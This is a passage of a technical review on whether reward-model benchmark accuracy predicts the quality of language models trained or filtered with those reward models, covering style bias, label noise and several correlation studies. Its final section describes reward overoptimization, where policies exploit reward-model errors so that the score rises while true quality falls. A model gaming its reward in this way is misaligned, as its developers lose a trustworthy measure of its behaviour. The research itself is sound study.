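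*AceMath* (2024), a paper on a set of mathematics models, reports that most reward models score about 30 percent or lower on RewardMATH, although scores on RewardBench's mathematics pairs exceed 95 percent. Part of the drop comes from choosing among ten answers instead of two. With the bell-curve errors of the worked example, a model right on 95 percent of pairs would pick the right answer from ten about 77 percent of the time, and a score of 30 percent on ten answers corresponds to about 73 percent on pairs. The extra answers therefore explain less than a third of the drop, and the rest suggests that RewardMATH's pairs are harder or offer fewer shortcuts.

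The ranking of the models also changed. According to the RewardMATH project page, Oasst-rm-2.1-pythia-1.4b, a small model near the top of the RewardBench ranking, scored lower on RewardMATH than the model at the bottom of that ranking. Most language models used as judges scored close to zero because they gave right and wrong solutions the same rating.

RewardMATH may have a shortcut of its own, since GPT-4 wrote all the correct solutions and a reward model could learn to recognise GPT-4's style. According to RewardMATH's project page, about 20 percent of the annotations in PRM800K, the dataset behind RewardBench's mathematics pairs, are wrong. The share of pairs with the wrong label must be lower, because ArmoRM scored 98.7 percent on them, and a model with perfect judgement would score only 80 percent if a fifth of the labels were wrong.

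### RM-Bench: style against correctness

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) measures how much a reward model relies on style. It has 1,327 prompts on chat, safety, mathematics and programming. For most prompts, GPT-4o wrote both the right and the wrong answer. In chat, it inserted factual errors into its own right answer. In mathematics and programming, the researchers sampled several attempts and kept one that passed an automatic check and one that failed. For dangerous requests, an uncensored model wrote the harmful answer.

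Each answer appears in three styles: short, detailed in plain text, and detailed with formatting such as headings and lists. Pairing every version of the right answer with every version of the wrong one gives nine comparisons per prompt.

- Easy comparisons (three): the right answer has the more elaborate style.
- Normal comparisons (three): both answers have the same style.
- Hard comparisons (three): the wrong answer has the more elaborate style.

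A model that always chose the more elaborate answer would score 100 on the easy comparisons, 0 on the hard ones and about 50 on the normal ones. The last row of the table comes from the Skywork-Reward-V2 paper, and the other rows come from Liu, Yao and colleagues.

| Reward model | Easy (%) | Normal (%) | Hard (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 | 70.1 |
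| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0 | 71.4 | 56.1 | 69.5 |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct, a chatbot | 57.5 | 67.6 | 69.4 | 64.8 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 88.6 | 67.1 | 34.9 | 63.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B (2025) | 91.9 | 85.7 | 70.1 | 82.6 |

The first Skywork model scored 92.5 on RewardBench, but here it does worse than guessing on hard comparisons, where the wrong answer has the more elaborate style. On the hard mathematics comparisons it scored 28.4 percent. SOLAR has the opposite bias and does best when the right answer is plainer. The 2025 model is much better, but it still scores about 22 points lower on hard comparisons than on easy ones.

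In one example, the reward model URM-LLaMa-3-8B gave 4.48 to a correct sentence about Schrödinger's cat and quantum superposition. It gave 4.47 to the same sentence with "superposition" wrongly replaced by "entanglement", and 4.66 to a longer version of the wrong sentence.

Some losses on the hard comparisons have causes other than style bias. In chat, the short answers average 40 tokens and the detailed ones more than 350, so the short answers leave out material that a user might want. Among the detailed chat answers, the wrong ones are about 15 percent longer than the right ones, so a preference for length could also lower the normal score.

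On natural pairs, the same preference can raise a model's score. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) found that human evaluators, GPT-4 and leading reward models all strongly favour lists, links, bold text and emojis. RM-Mistral-7B had the best score on RewardBench's older human-preference sets but only 34.9 percent on RM-Bench's hard comparisons. Its bias toward elaborate answers may have helped it predict what people chose. A high score for predicting votes is therefore poor evidence that a model can detect errors, though this isn't a fault in the test if the aim is to predict votes.

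### reWordBench: rewording that keeps the meaning

The format swap is one of 28 changes that Wu and colleagues made to RewardBench's pairs. None of them should change which answer is better. Some imitate ordinary variation, such as paraphrases, typos and text that has gone through speech recognition. Others are artificial, such as putting ten quotation marks around each answer. A few are meant to mislead the model, for example by adding the comment "# bad" to every line of the working program and "# good" to every line of the faulty one.

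In tests of ten leading reward models, accuracy dropped sharply across all types and sizes of model when the pairs were changed. Among the seven that output a score directly, the model that was most accurate on the original pairs lost its lead under 18 of the 28 changes.

Wu and colleagues also trained two reward models, one in the standard way and one with an added penalty for giving different scores to an answer and its paraphrase.

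| Section of RewardBench | Standard model, original pairs (%) | Standard model, changed pairs (%) | Drop from paraphrasing alone (points) | Model with the penalty, original pairs (%) | Model with the penalty, changed pairs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6 | 78.3 | 5.0 | 90.5 | 82.6 |
| Chat Hard | 70.6 | 54.1 | 6.6 | 66.4 | 57.7 |
| Safety | 84.6 | 75.3 | 11.8 | 78.9 | 73.1 |
| Reasoning | 86.6 | 65.9 | 4.9 | 84.9 | 69.1 |

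Paraphrasing is the best guide to how fragile a score is in ordinary use, and outside Safety it lowered scores by 5 to 7 points. The larger overall drops include results on deliberately strange inputs that a deployed reward model might never receive. Some of the drop from paraphrasing may be an artefact, because a language model did the rewording and could have fixed a mistake in the wrong answer or added one to the right answer. Wu and colleagues checked only a small number of the paraphrases by hand.

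Of the last two models, the standard one scores higher on the original pairs in every section. On the changed pairs, the model with the penalty scores higher in every section except Safety, even though its training included only one kind of change, paraphrasing.

Reward models may have become less fragile since then, at least in mathematics. *Reward Auditor* (2025) made similar changes to the mathematics questions in RM-Bench and RewardBench 2 and found that reward models were generally robust on both. Skywork-Reward-V2 had a noticeably higher risk of failure on RewardBench 2's questions than on RM-Bench's.

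### Wrong labels

Suppose 3 percent of a benchmark's labels are wrong, and a model's errors are independent of them. The correction formula from the section on ceilings affects a score of 70 very differently from a score of 95.

| | Score of 70 | Score of 95 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy if every label were right (%) | 71.3 | 97.9 |
| Recorded errors per 100 pairs | 30 | 5 |
| Recorded errors that come from wrong labels | 2.1 | 2.9 |
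| Share of recorded errors that come from wrong labels (%) | 7 | 59 |

The wrong labels hardly matter for the weaker model, but they account for most of the stronger model's apparent mistakes, so a developer who studies those mistakes will mainly be looking at errors in the benchmark. The wrong labels also make progress look smaller than it is. If the next model scores 96, its recorded errors fall by a fifth, but its real errors fall by about half, from 2.1 to 1.1 percent. A model with perfect judgement would score 97, and any model that scores higher must agree with some of the wrong labels.

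This may have happened in RewardBench's Chat section. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) used a statistical method from educational testing to find suspicious labels, and lists 15 flagged pairs in Chat. All 15 come from the AlpacaEval subsets, whose labels are based on chatbots' win rates. In one, the user asks for corrections to a transcript. The rejected answer is a clean rewrite, while the chosen answer adds a list of ten explanations, some of them wrong.

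If all 15 labels are wrong, a perfect judge would score 95.8 on Chat. FsfairX scored 99.4, which is about two errors in 358 pairs, so its choices must have matched at least 13 of the flagged labels. A bias toward long answers would produce that result, since the labels favor the longer answer in pairs like the transcript one. But some of the flagged labels may be debatable rather than wrong.

Another check of RewardBench found almost no wrong labels. In *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025), three doctoral students judged 50 of the pairs that the ten best models most often got wrong, and their majority vote matched the label on 49. The two results are compatible, because checking the pairs that models miss can't uncover a wrong label that the models agree with. An audit should therefore also include a random sample of the pairs they get right.

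Natural labels are harder to audit, because it is often unclear what would make one wrong. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) flagged 450 of the 8,552 test pairs in Anthropic's helpful and harmless data. Gemini 3.1 Pro judged 191 of the flagged labels wrong. Models from at least two of three companies agreed on 118 of these, and models from all three agreed on 38. Flagged examples were at fault only about 1.7 times as often as random ones, so many unflagged labels would fail the same check. Even the figure of 191, about 2 percent of the test, is therefore not an estimate of the error rate.

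Accuracy is also a weak indicator of wrong labels in the training data. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) trained reward models on the same Anthropic data after randomly swapping some of the labels. Swapping a tenth of them lowered accuracy by only 0.9 points. Swapping half leaves no information about quality in the labels, but the resulting model still tended to score longer answers higher. The correlation between an answer's length and its score was 0.39, up from 0.16 with no labels swapped.

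### Curated pairs that are designed to remove shortcuts

Curation can also help expose a reward model's weaknesses, so these problems don't show that curated pairs are worse than natural ones. RM-Bench is curated, and it could expose the effect of style only because it controlled style. LLMBar's trick pairs, also curated, revealed a weakness in Starling-RM-34B that its Chat score had hidden. JudgeBench, also curated, labels answers by correctness and takes both answers in a pair from the same strong model, which removes the author as a clue. In May 2025, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) reported that the best reward model's accuracy on JudgeBench was 64.3 percent. It also described RewardBench as "no longer relevant" for comparing the top models, partly because of the boxed answers.

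Trick pairs stop working as a test once developers train on similar ones. The Skywork data includes OffsetBias, a set of about 8,500 pairs in which the rejected answer is well written but contains a specific error. When Liu and colleagues trained the same Gemma model on two datasets, it scored 71.7 on Chat Hard with Preference 700K and 91.4 with the Skywork data. The Skywork-trained model may have learned to read instructions more carefully, or to recognize trick pairs. Its poor results on both parts of PPE are a reason to doubt that it became a better judge in general.

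## What the score has predicted about the resulting language model

Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B scored 93.8 on RewardBench, ahead of ArmoRM's 90.4, but 56.6 on the Chatbot Arena votes, behind ArmoRM's 60.6. A developer who picked the higher-scoring reward model would therefore make a different choice depending on the test. Finding out which choice is better requires training or filtering a policy with each reward model and comparing the resulting answers.

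Several research groups have done this with enough reward models to see whether the more accurate ones lead to better answers. They report the result as a correlation, which runs from −1 to 1. Pearson's correlation is 1 if answer quality, plotted against accuracy, falls on a rising straight line. Spearman's is 1 if the reward models rank in the same order on accuracy and answer quality.

### Ten reward models that took turns as the gold reward

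We can't know what people would think of every answer a policy might write. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, therefore used one reward model as the gold reward, the standard of true quality in their experiment, and tested how well other reward models could substitute for it.

1. They gathered 112,400 preference pairs from public datasets and made ten versions of the training data, swapping the chosen and rejected labels in a different share of the pairs each time.
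2. They trained a reward model on each version, starting from Llama 3 8B Instruct.
3. They optimised a policy, also Llama 3 8B Instruct, for each reward model, once with best-of-n and once with PPO. The prompts were the 2,733 distinct ones in RewardBench. For best-of-n, each reward model picked from 1,280 answers per prompt.
4. They treated one reward model as the gold reward and the other nine as stand-ins, then repeated this with each of the ten in the gold role. That gave 90 combinations.

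Accuracy here is the share of RewardBench pairs that the stand-in ranks in the same order as the gold reward. The benchmark's labels are not used, so there is no label noise and the maximum accuracy is 100 percent.

The outcome measure compares what the policy gained from the stand-in with what it would have gained from the gold reward itself. If J is the average gold reward of a policy's answers, then

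normalised drop ratio = (J after optimising for the stand-in − J at the start) / (J after optimising for the gold reward − J at the start)

Suppose the policy starts at 1.0, reaches 5.0 with the gold reward, and reaches 3.8 with the stand-in. The ratio is 2.8 / 4.0, or 0.7. It is negative if the stand-in made the policy worse. Wen and colleagues use this ratio as their measure of "regret", although a higher ratio is better. A positive correlation between accuracy and this ratio therefore supports relying on accuracy.

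| Relationship between accuracy and outcome | Best-of-n | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Spearman correlation | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| Pearson correlation | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| Kendall correlation | 0.66 | 0.47 |
| Mean reciprocal rank | 0.63 | 0.52 |

The Kendall correlation is the easiest to interpret in practical terms because it compares results two at a time. A value of 0.66 means that the more accurate of two stand-in reward models gave the better outcome about 83 percent of the time. With PPO, it did so about 73 percent of the time.

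Mean reciprocal rank measures how well accuracy identifies the stand-in that leads to the best policy. For each of the ten gold rewards, the score is 1 if the most accurate stand-in led to the best policy, 1/2 if it led to the second best, and so on, and these scores are averaged. Picking one of the nine stand-ins at random would average 0.31. Accuracy did better than that, but the most accurate stand-in often did not produce the best policy.

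Reward models with similar accuracy also led to quite different outcomes. Two reward models agree equally often whichever one is used as the gold reward, so swapping their roles gives two cases with identical accuracy. The outcomes in the two cases often differed, with more extreme values under PPO.

The main PPO runs had no penalty for drifting from the starting policy, although developers usually add one. Wen and colleagues varied the penalty in a further test.

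| Strength of the penalty | Spearman correlation | Mean reciprocal rank |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.05 | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| 0.10 | 0.63 | 0.38 |

A moderate penalty seems to make accuracy a better guide to the overall order but a worse guide to the winner. At a penalty of 0.10, choosing the most accurate stand-in was only slightly better than choosing at random. However, the first row of the table used the same reward models as the main experiment, also with no penalty, so the two results should match. The Spearman correlation is 0.48 in the table and 0.61 in the main experiment, and Wen and colleagues do not explain the difference. If two sets of PPO results can differ that much, the smaller differences in the table may mean nothing.

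Accuracy on one kind of prompt helped predict best-of-n results on the same kind. The Spearman correlation between accuracy and results was 0.72 for programming and 0.61 for mathematics, while accuracy on chat pairs had a correlation of only 0.29 with mathematics results. This pattern disappeared under PPO. Accuracy on mathematics pairs had a correlation of 0.15 with mathematics results, and the best predictor of results on chat prompts was accuracy on safety pairs, at 0.61. This may be because PPO trains a single policy on all the prompts together, so what it learns from one kind affects its answers to the others.

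Swapping labels at random is an artificial way to make a reward model worse, because real reward models differ in their biases, such as favoring long answers, and in their training data. Wen and colleagues varied reward models in two other ways, both with best-of-n. They built one set from Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and trained the other on increasingly large portions of the same data. The correlation was much lower in the second set, possibly because those reward models were so similar.

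They also had each of a set of publicly available reward models pick the best of 32 answers, and had GPT-4o grade the chosen answers on MT-Bench. Reward models with higher RewardBench scores tended to pick answers with higher grades, but the grades still varied among reward models with about the same score.

### Nine reward models and 12,190 human votes

Frick and colleagues used human judgments instead of a gold reward to measure the outcome. They chose nine general-purpose reward models that were popular, recent and high on the RewardBench ranking, because they expected these to be the hardest to tell apart. Each reward model ranked the same 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts, and they used its ranking to form the pairs for training Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with DPO. The rest of the training was the same for all nine.

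The nine trained policies ran on Chatbot Arena for six days in September 2024, along with three unmodified Llama models. Visitors cast 12,190 votes, about 2,030 involving each model. The table lists the resulting Arena scores beside each reward model's accuracy on the two parts of PPE.

| Reward model used for training | Arena score of the policy | 95% interval | Accuracy on Arena votes (%) | Accuracy on correctness pairs (%) |
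|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Untouched Llama 3.1 70B Instruct* | 1228 | 1218 to 1238 | | |
| Athene-RM-70B | 1216 | 1206 to 1226 | 66.6 | 69 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 1209 | 1199 to 1219 | 64.6 | 62 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 1204 | 1194 to 1212 | 62.1 | 60 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 1200 | 1191 to 1209 | 59.1 | 64 |
| ArmoRM | 1189 | 1181 to 1198 | 60.6 | 61 |
| *Untouched Llama 3.1 8B Instruct (the starting point)* | 1178 | 1168 to 1187 | | |
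| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 1176 | 1166 to 1185 | 62.4 | 61 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 1173 | 1163 to 1182 | 56.6 | 56 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 1173 | 1163 to 1182 | 61.0 | 63 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 1172 | 1163 to 1180 | 59.3 | 61 |
| *Untouched Llama 3 8B Instruct* | 1152 | 1143 to 1162 | | |

Training with Athene-RM-70B closed about three quarters of the gap between the small Llama model and the 70-billion-parameter one, which had no such training. Four of the nine reward models brought no measurable gain, including both Skywork models, which had scored 92.5 and 93.8 on RewardBench. The policy trained with ArmoRM finished 16 points above the one trained with the larger Skywork model, so in this case accuracy on the Arena votes predicted the result better than RewardBench did, though the two policies' intervals just overlap.

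The practical differences among the nine policies are modest. The best scored 44 points above the worst, which means it would win about 56 percent of comparisons between the two.

Accuracy on the Arena votes best predicted the outcome. For the nine reward models in the table, its correlation with the Arena score is 0.71, compared with 0.60 for accuracy on the correctness pairs. Frick and colleagues report a correlation of 0.77 for their evaluations, and 0.80 when they judged each reward model mainly by the categories of prompt on which it did worst. They suggest that a policy can exploit a weakness in any one category during training.

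A reward model's accuracy on individual votes predicted the quality of the resulting language model better than its ranking of chatbots did. Frick and colleagues used each reward model to rank 20 chatbots and found almost no correlation between how closely that ranking matched the human one and how good the resulting language model was. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B matched the human ranking most closely, yet the language model trained with it was no better than the starting model. Training depends on the reward model's choices between answers from the same language model, which ranking chatbots doesn't test.

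### How much nine reward models can establish

A correlation of 0.71 from nine results is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.9. It also depends heavily on the two Athene models, which rank highest on both measures. Without them, the correlation for the other seven is 0.28. Four of the PPE paper's authors also worked on Athene, which is a further reason to repeat the test with other developers' reward models.

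The votes show that the top four policies in the table are better than the bottom four, but they do little to order the policies within each group, because the intervals in each group all overlap. Accuracy doesn't cleanly separate the two groups. OffsetBias is in the upper group with an accuracy of 59.1 percent, while Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B is in the lower group with 62.4 percent.

Frick and colleagues also compared the outcome with seven measures in each of seven categories for the human votes and five measures on each of five tests for correctness, which gives 74 correlations before any averaging. With only nine reward models, some of these would be high by chance, and the highest probably overstate how well the same measures would predict the outcome in a new experiment.

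RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the outcome. Frick and colleagues present this as a change that occurred as reward models improved. But they chose reward models from the top of that benchmark, and any correlation is hard to see when scores span a narrow range. Suppose a benchmark predicts the outcome well across all reward models, with a correlation of 0.8, but an experiment includes only reward models whose scores are a fifth as spread out. The expected correlation among these is about 0.26, and with nine of them, the observed correlation would be negative about a quarter of the time.

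The negative result therefore suggests that, among reward models already near the top in 2024, a few more points on RewardBench were no reason to expect a better policy. It is only weak evidence that a higher score does harm.

The training prompts, the test votes and the outcome votes also came largely from one platform, Chatbot Arena. Of the 8,000 training prompts, 7,000 came from the same collection of conversations as PPE's test votes, and visitors to the site cast the outcome votes. A reward model that had learned what these visitors like, including habits of style, would do well at every stage.

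Length is one such habit. The baseline that favours the longer answer matched 59.8 percent of the test votes, a higher share than three of the nine reward models achieved. Frick and colleagues recalculated the Arena scores with a statistical adjustment for length and formatting. The ranking hardly changed, but the best policy's lead over the starting model fell from 38 points to 32. The correlations with accuracy on human votes fell slightly and those with accuracy on the correctness pairs stayed the same, so style explains some of the result but not most of it.

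A test that matches the Arena's visitors is an advantage for a developer whose users resemble them. Someone training a model to solve chemistry problems has less reason to expect the same relationship between the test score and the resulting model's performance.

### Best-of-16 with 113 reward models

Malik and colleagues had far more reward models, because they trained 120 of their own with different starting models, data and settings. They used 113 reward models with a wide range of RewardBench 2 scores for best-of-n. The language model Tulu 3 8B SFT generated 16 answers to each prompt from seven tests of mathematics, programming, factual knowledge, reasoning, instruction following and general chat. For each reward model, they measured the average test result of the answers it picked.

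The Pearson correlation between that average and the RewardBench 2 score was 0.87, which is too high to be due to chance with 113 reward models. If both measures follow bell curves, the higher-scoring of two randomly picked reward models would give the better result about 84 percent of the time. That is close to the 83 percent for best-of-n in the experiment with swapped labels.

That percentage applies to reward models picked at random from a very mixed group. Two leading reward models a few points apart are harder to rank than a typical pair, because the group includes many clearly worse models. The 0.87 also describes an average over seven tests. The correlations were lower for IFEval and for PopQA, a test of factual knowledge. Results on these two tests were less related to the rest, so a single score could not predict all seven well.

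Among the domains of RewardBench 2, Factuality had the highest correlation with the average result on the seven tests, and Math was an especially good predictor of results in mathematics and programming. Focus and Ties had lower correlations, and a high Focus score did little to predict gains on these tests. Malik and colleagues point out that none of the tests directly measures what those two domains cover, so the low correlations don't show that the domains are worthless.

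Frick and colleagues also tested best-of-n on PPE's correctness data, recording how often the answer each reward model scored highest, out of 32 per prompt, was correct. Across the nine reward models in the Arena table, this rate correlated at about 0.95 with accuracy on PPE's correctness pairs and at about 0.66 with accuracy on the Arena votes. The first correlation is so high partly because the test pairs come from the same sets of answers, but it shows that pairwise accuracy can predict results very well when the test closely resembles the use.

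ArmoRM also did better than Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B on this measure, picking a correct answer about 57 percent of the time, compared with 53 percent for Skywork. Their order is reversed on RewardBench 2, where ArmoRM scores 66.5 and Skywork 75.8. Even a benchmark with a correlation of 0.87 can put two particular reward models in the wrong order, especially when the prompts and the policy change.

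### PPO with 17 reward models

The relationship changed when Malik and colleagues used reward models for training. They ran PPO with 17 of them, starting from the same Tulu model each time, and averaged the results over nine tests. The starting model scored 54.1. Tulu 3 8B DPO, a version trained with DPO on the preference data that many of these reward models learned from, scored 60.3.

The reward models with the lowest RewardBench 2 scores gave poor policies. But those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 all gave policies about as good as the DPO version, and the best policy was slightly better. Within that range, a higher score therefore brought little or no gain. Malik and colleagues note that this agrees with *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which also found that reward models with different accuracies gave similar results in PPO.

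Some of the reward models with the highest benchmark scores did worse than this, producing policies well below the level of the others. These reward models all had a mismatch with the policy, which took one of two forms.

- Different starting model: The reward model began as Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, while the policy was Tulu 3 8B SFT. This had the larger effect.
- Different prompts: The reward model had trained only on the Skywork data, while the PPO prompts came from the Tulu preference data.

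The first kind is surprising because the two starting models share the same Llama 3.1 8B base model and differ only in their later training. The drop also remained when Malik and colleagues repeated the runs with a weaker penalty for drifting from the starting policy.

A developer relying only on the benchmark could easily make this mistake. Among reward models trained on the combined Tulu and Skywork data, the best one built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 72.8 on RewardBench 2, and the best one built on Tulu 3 8B SFT scored 68.2. But the results favour the lower-scoring model for training a Tulu policy with PPO. Malik and colleagues recommend applying a high-scoring reward model's recipe to one's own starting model instead of downloading the reward model.

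All 17 reward models in the experiment share the policy's tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens, because mixing tokenizers is complicated to implement. The experiment therefore did not directly test reward models from more distant families. For each reward model, Malik and colleagues reported the best version of the policy from any point in training, across several settings. If a weak reward model improved the policy at first and damaged it later, the damage would not appear in the results. This may partly explain why so many reward models looked equally good.

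### A 2026 test of personal preferences

The earlier experiments all measured whether answers were better in general. In *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) studied whether a benchmark could predict how well a reward model serves individual users. They took questions from an existing dataset that lists what each user wanted the answer to cover. Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer that followed the list and another that avoided it, giving 2,830 pairs.

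Human raters found both answers good in general. On a scale from 1 to 5, even the rejected answers averaged at least 4.3 for factuality, relevance and helpfulness. On the user's own list, the chosen answers averaged more than 4.8 and the rejected ones less than 1.5. Gemini 3 Flash had the highest accuracy in any of the benchmark's three subject areas, at 75.9 percent. In the main test, the reward models received no information about the user, although the labels depended on it, so they had to rely on whatever each user's wishes had in common with most people's.

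Ma and colleagues compared accuracy with outcomes for six reward models, three from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series and three from InternLM2. The policy was Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small language model. A larger Qwen model, given the user's list, graded the policy's answers after best-of-16 and after PPO. The table gives the Spearman correlations for the new benchmark and for two older sets of personalised preferences.

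| Benchmark | Best-of-16 | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena-Personalized | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| PRISM-Personalized | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| Personalized RewardBench | 0.26 | 0.37 |

Ma and colleagues describe the relationship as strong, but these correlations are low, and six reward models are too few to tell them from chance. About a third of random orderings of six models would reach a correlation of 0.26, and about a quarter would reach 0.37. The paper defends the rankings by citing narrow margins of error on each reward model's accuracy, which is measured on at least 767 pairs. Using more pairs makes each accuracy more precise, but the correlations are still based on only six reward models.

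The new benchmark did better on measures that give more weight to the best reward models. On one of these, normalised discounted cumulative gain, where a perfect ordering scores 1, it scored 0.92 for best-of-16, against 0.66 and 0.70 for the older sets. However, it had an advantage over the older sets because the trained policies answered the benchmark's own questions and the grader used the same lists that had produced the benchmark's labels. The comparison supports using a test that matches the intended use, but it can't show that the new benchmark would predict results for other users and questions.

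### Comparing the experiments

| Experiment | Reward models | Use | Judge of the outcome | Relationship with accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | 10, in 90 combinations | Best-of-1,280 | Gold reward model | Spearman 0.75 |
| Wen and colleagues | 10, in 90 combinations | PPO | Gold reward model | Spearman 0.61 |
| Frick and colleagues | 9 | DPO | Chatbot Arena visitors | Pearson 0.71 for Arena votes, negative for RewardBench |
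| Malik and colleagues | 113 | Best-of-16 | Seven tests | Pearson 0.87 |
| Malik and colleagues | 17 | PPO | Nine tests | Level from 49.8 to 68.5, lower with a mismatch |
| Ma and colleagues | 6 | Best-of-16 | Language model with the user's list | Spearman 0.26 |
| Ma and colleagues | 6 | PPO | Language model with the user's list | Spearman 0.37 |

In both of the larger experiments, accuracy predicted best-of-n results better than PPO results. This makes sense, because choosing among answers from a fixed policy is close to what an accuracy test requires. The 2026 results show the opposite, but in a ranking of six, the difference between 0.26 and 0.37 is too small to count against the pattern.

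The clearest disagreement is over RewardBench, whose scores were positively related to best-of-32 results on MT-Bench but negatively related to the Arena scores of policies trained with DPO. The uses and the judges were different, but the choice of reward models probably matters most. Malik and colleagues tested 17 reward models on several benchmarks and found a correlation of 0.94 between RewardBench scores and accuracy on PPE's Arena votes. If accuracy on the votes had a correlation of 0.71 with an outcome for those 17 models, RewardBench scores would have a correlation of at least 0.4 with it, so the two measures could not predict it in opposite directions. Results on the two tests diverge among the leading reward models of 2024, some of whose developers had used RewardBench to guide their choices.

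PPO results levelled off in one experiment and kept a correlation of 0.61 with accuracy in the other. The reward models trained on swapped labels differed only in how much noise their training data contained, and all of them shared the policy's starting model, so the mismatches that disrupted the order in the 17-model experiment could not arise. The gold reward also has no upper limit, while a policy's test results may stop improving once it has learned all it can from the training.

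A mismatch in starting models doesn't explain the DPO results. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B comes from the same family as the policy it helped train, and that policy showed no gain. InternLM2-7B-Reward comes from a different family, and its policy gained 26 points. In that experiment, though, the reward models only ranked answers the starting policy had already written. In PPO, the reward model keeps scoring new answers as the policy changes, so a mismatch could do more harm. Frick and colleagues warn that their results may not hold for PPO.

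The results also seem to conflict on which labels make the best test. Human votes predicted the DPO results best, while RewardBench 2, whose labels mostly depend on correctness, predicted best-of-16 results well. But visitors' votes decided the DPO results, and tests with mostly checkable answers decided the best-of-16 results. The same pattern appears within one group of nine reward models in PPE. Accuracy on votes predicted later votes better than accuracy on correctness pairs did (0.71 against 0.60), and accuracy on correctness pairs was better at predicting success in picking correct answers (0.95 against 0.66). With nine models the first difference could easily be chance, but the second is larger, and both favour the test whose labels resemble the outcome.

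## Why equally accurate reward models can train unequal policies

Two reward models with the same accuracy can make mistakes on different answers and spread their scores differently over the answers a policy writes. Both differences affect training. If a reward model's errors were purely random, accuracy would be enough to predict how much a policy could gain from best-of-n.

### Random errors

Wen and colleagues assume that a reward model's score is an answer's true quality plus an error, that both follow bell curves, and that the error is unrelated to the quality. Optimization then favours answers that are good and also answers that are merely lucky. If σq and σe are the standard deviations of quality and error, the share of any increase in score that is a real increase in quality is

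d = σq² / (σq² + σe²)

When the two standard deviations are equal, d is 0.5, so a policy whose average score rises by 2 units has improved by 1.

Wen and colleagues write accuracy against true quality as an integral and solve it numerically. A standard result for two correlated normal variables gives the same answer directly. The correlation between score and quality is √d, and the chance that they put two random answers in the same order is

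accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(√d) / π

Rearranging gives d = sin²(π × (accuracy − 1/2)), with the angle in radians. The last column of the table gives the improvement from best-of-n as a share of the improvement from choosing by true quality. In this model, this share equals √d for every n.

| Accuracy against true quality (%) | Share of the score increase that is real (d) | Share of the possible best-of-n gain |
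|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.10 | 0.31 |
| 70 | 0.35 | 0.59 |
| 75 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 80 | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| 90 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| 95 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

The formula applies only to pairs drawn at random from answers like the policy's own. A reward model with σq and σe both equal to 1 would score 75 percent on such pairs but 98 percent on pairs chosen to be 3 units apart in quality. Putting that 98 percent into the formula would suggest that almost all of the gain was real, when only half was.

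Label noise has the opposite effect, since it makes d look too low. Suppose labellers also judge quality with independent bell-curve errors, as in the bell-curve estimates of the accuracy ceiling. If two labellers agree at rate A, then

d = sin²(π × (observed accuracy − 1/2)) / sin(π × (A − 1/2))

An observed accuracy of 70 percent can then mean very different things.

| Labels | Accuracy against true quality (%) | d |
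|---|---|---|
| Always right | 70 | 0.35 |
| Two people agree 73 percent of the time | 76 | 0.52 |
| Two people agree 63 percent of the time | 88 | 0.87 |

The simpler correction, which treats every label as equally likely to be wrong, would give d as 0.64 and 0.89 in the last two rows.

Two equally accurate reward models, tested on the same answers with clean labels, would have the same d and so the same best-of-n results. But for some of the reward models Wen and colleagues tested, the best-of-n results were far from the curve the formula predicted.

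### Errors that optimization finds

Random normal errors slow a policy's improvement but never reverse it. If these were the only errors, true quality would rise as long as the score did. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that true quality often rises and then falls, even as the score keeps rising.

Their gold reward was a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90 percent of those labels and then optimized policies against these smaller models. They measured how far each policy had moved from its starting point by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two policies give every answer the same probability and grows as those probabilities differ more. For best-of-n, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, or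 about 1.8 for n = 16, 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 10 for n = 60,000.

With D as the square root of this divergence, two formulas fitted the change in gold reward:

best-of-n: D × (α − βD)

reinforcement learning: D × (α − β log D)

α measures how quickly quality improves at first, and β measures how strongly overoptimization reduces it. For best-of-n, quality peaks when D reaches α/(2β) and then declines. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it still fitted when they extended the experiment to 60,000.

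They think the decline mostly comes from policies reaching kinds of answers that the reward model never saw in training. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may learn that length is good without limit. A policy can then keep adding text after the extra length has stopped helping. In their experiments, β fell as reward models grew, which they interpret as greater robustness.

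Wen and colleagues' curves show the same contrast among reward models with similar accuracy. With one gold reward, quality hardly fell as best-of-n optimization increased, but with another it fell noticeably for almost every proxy reward model.

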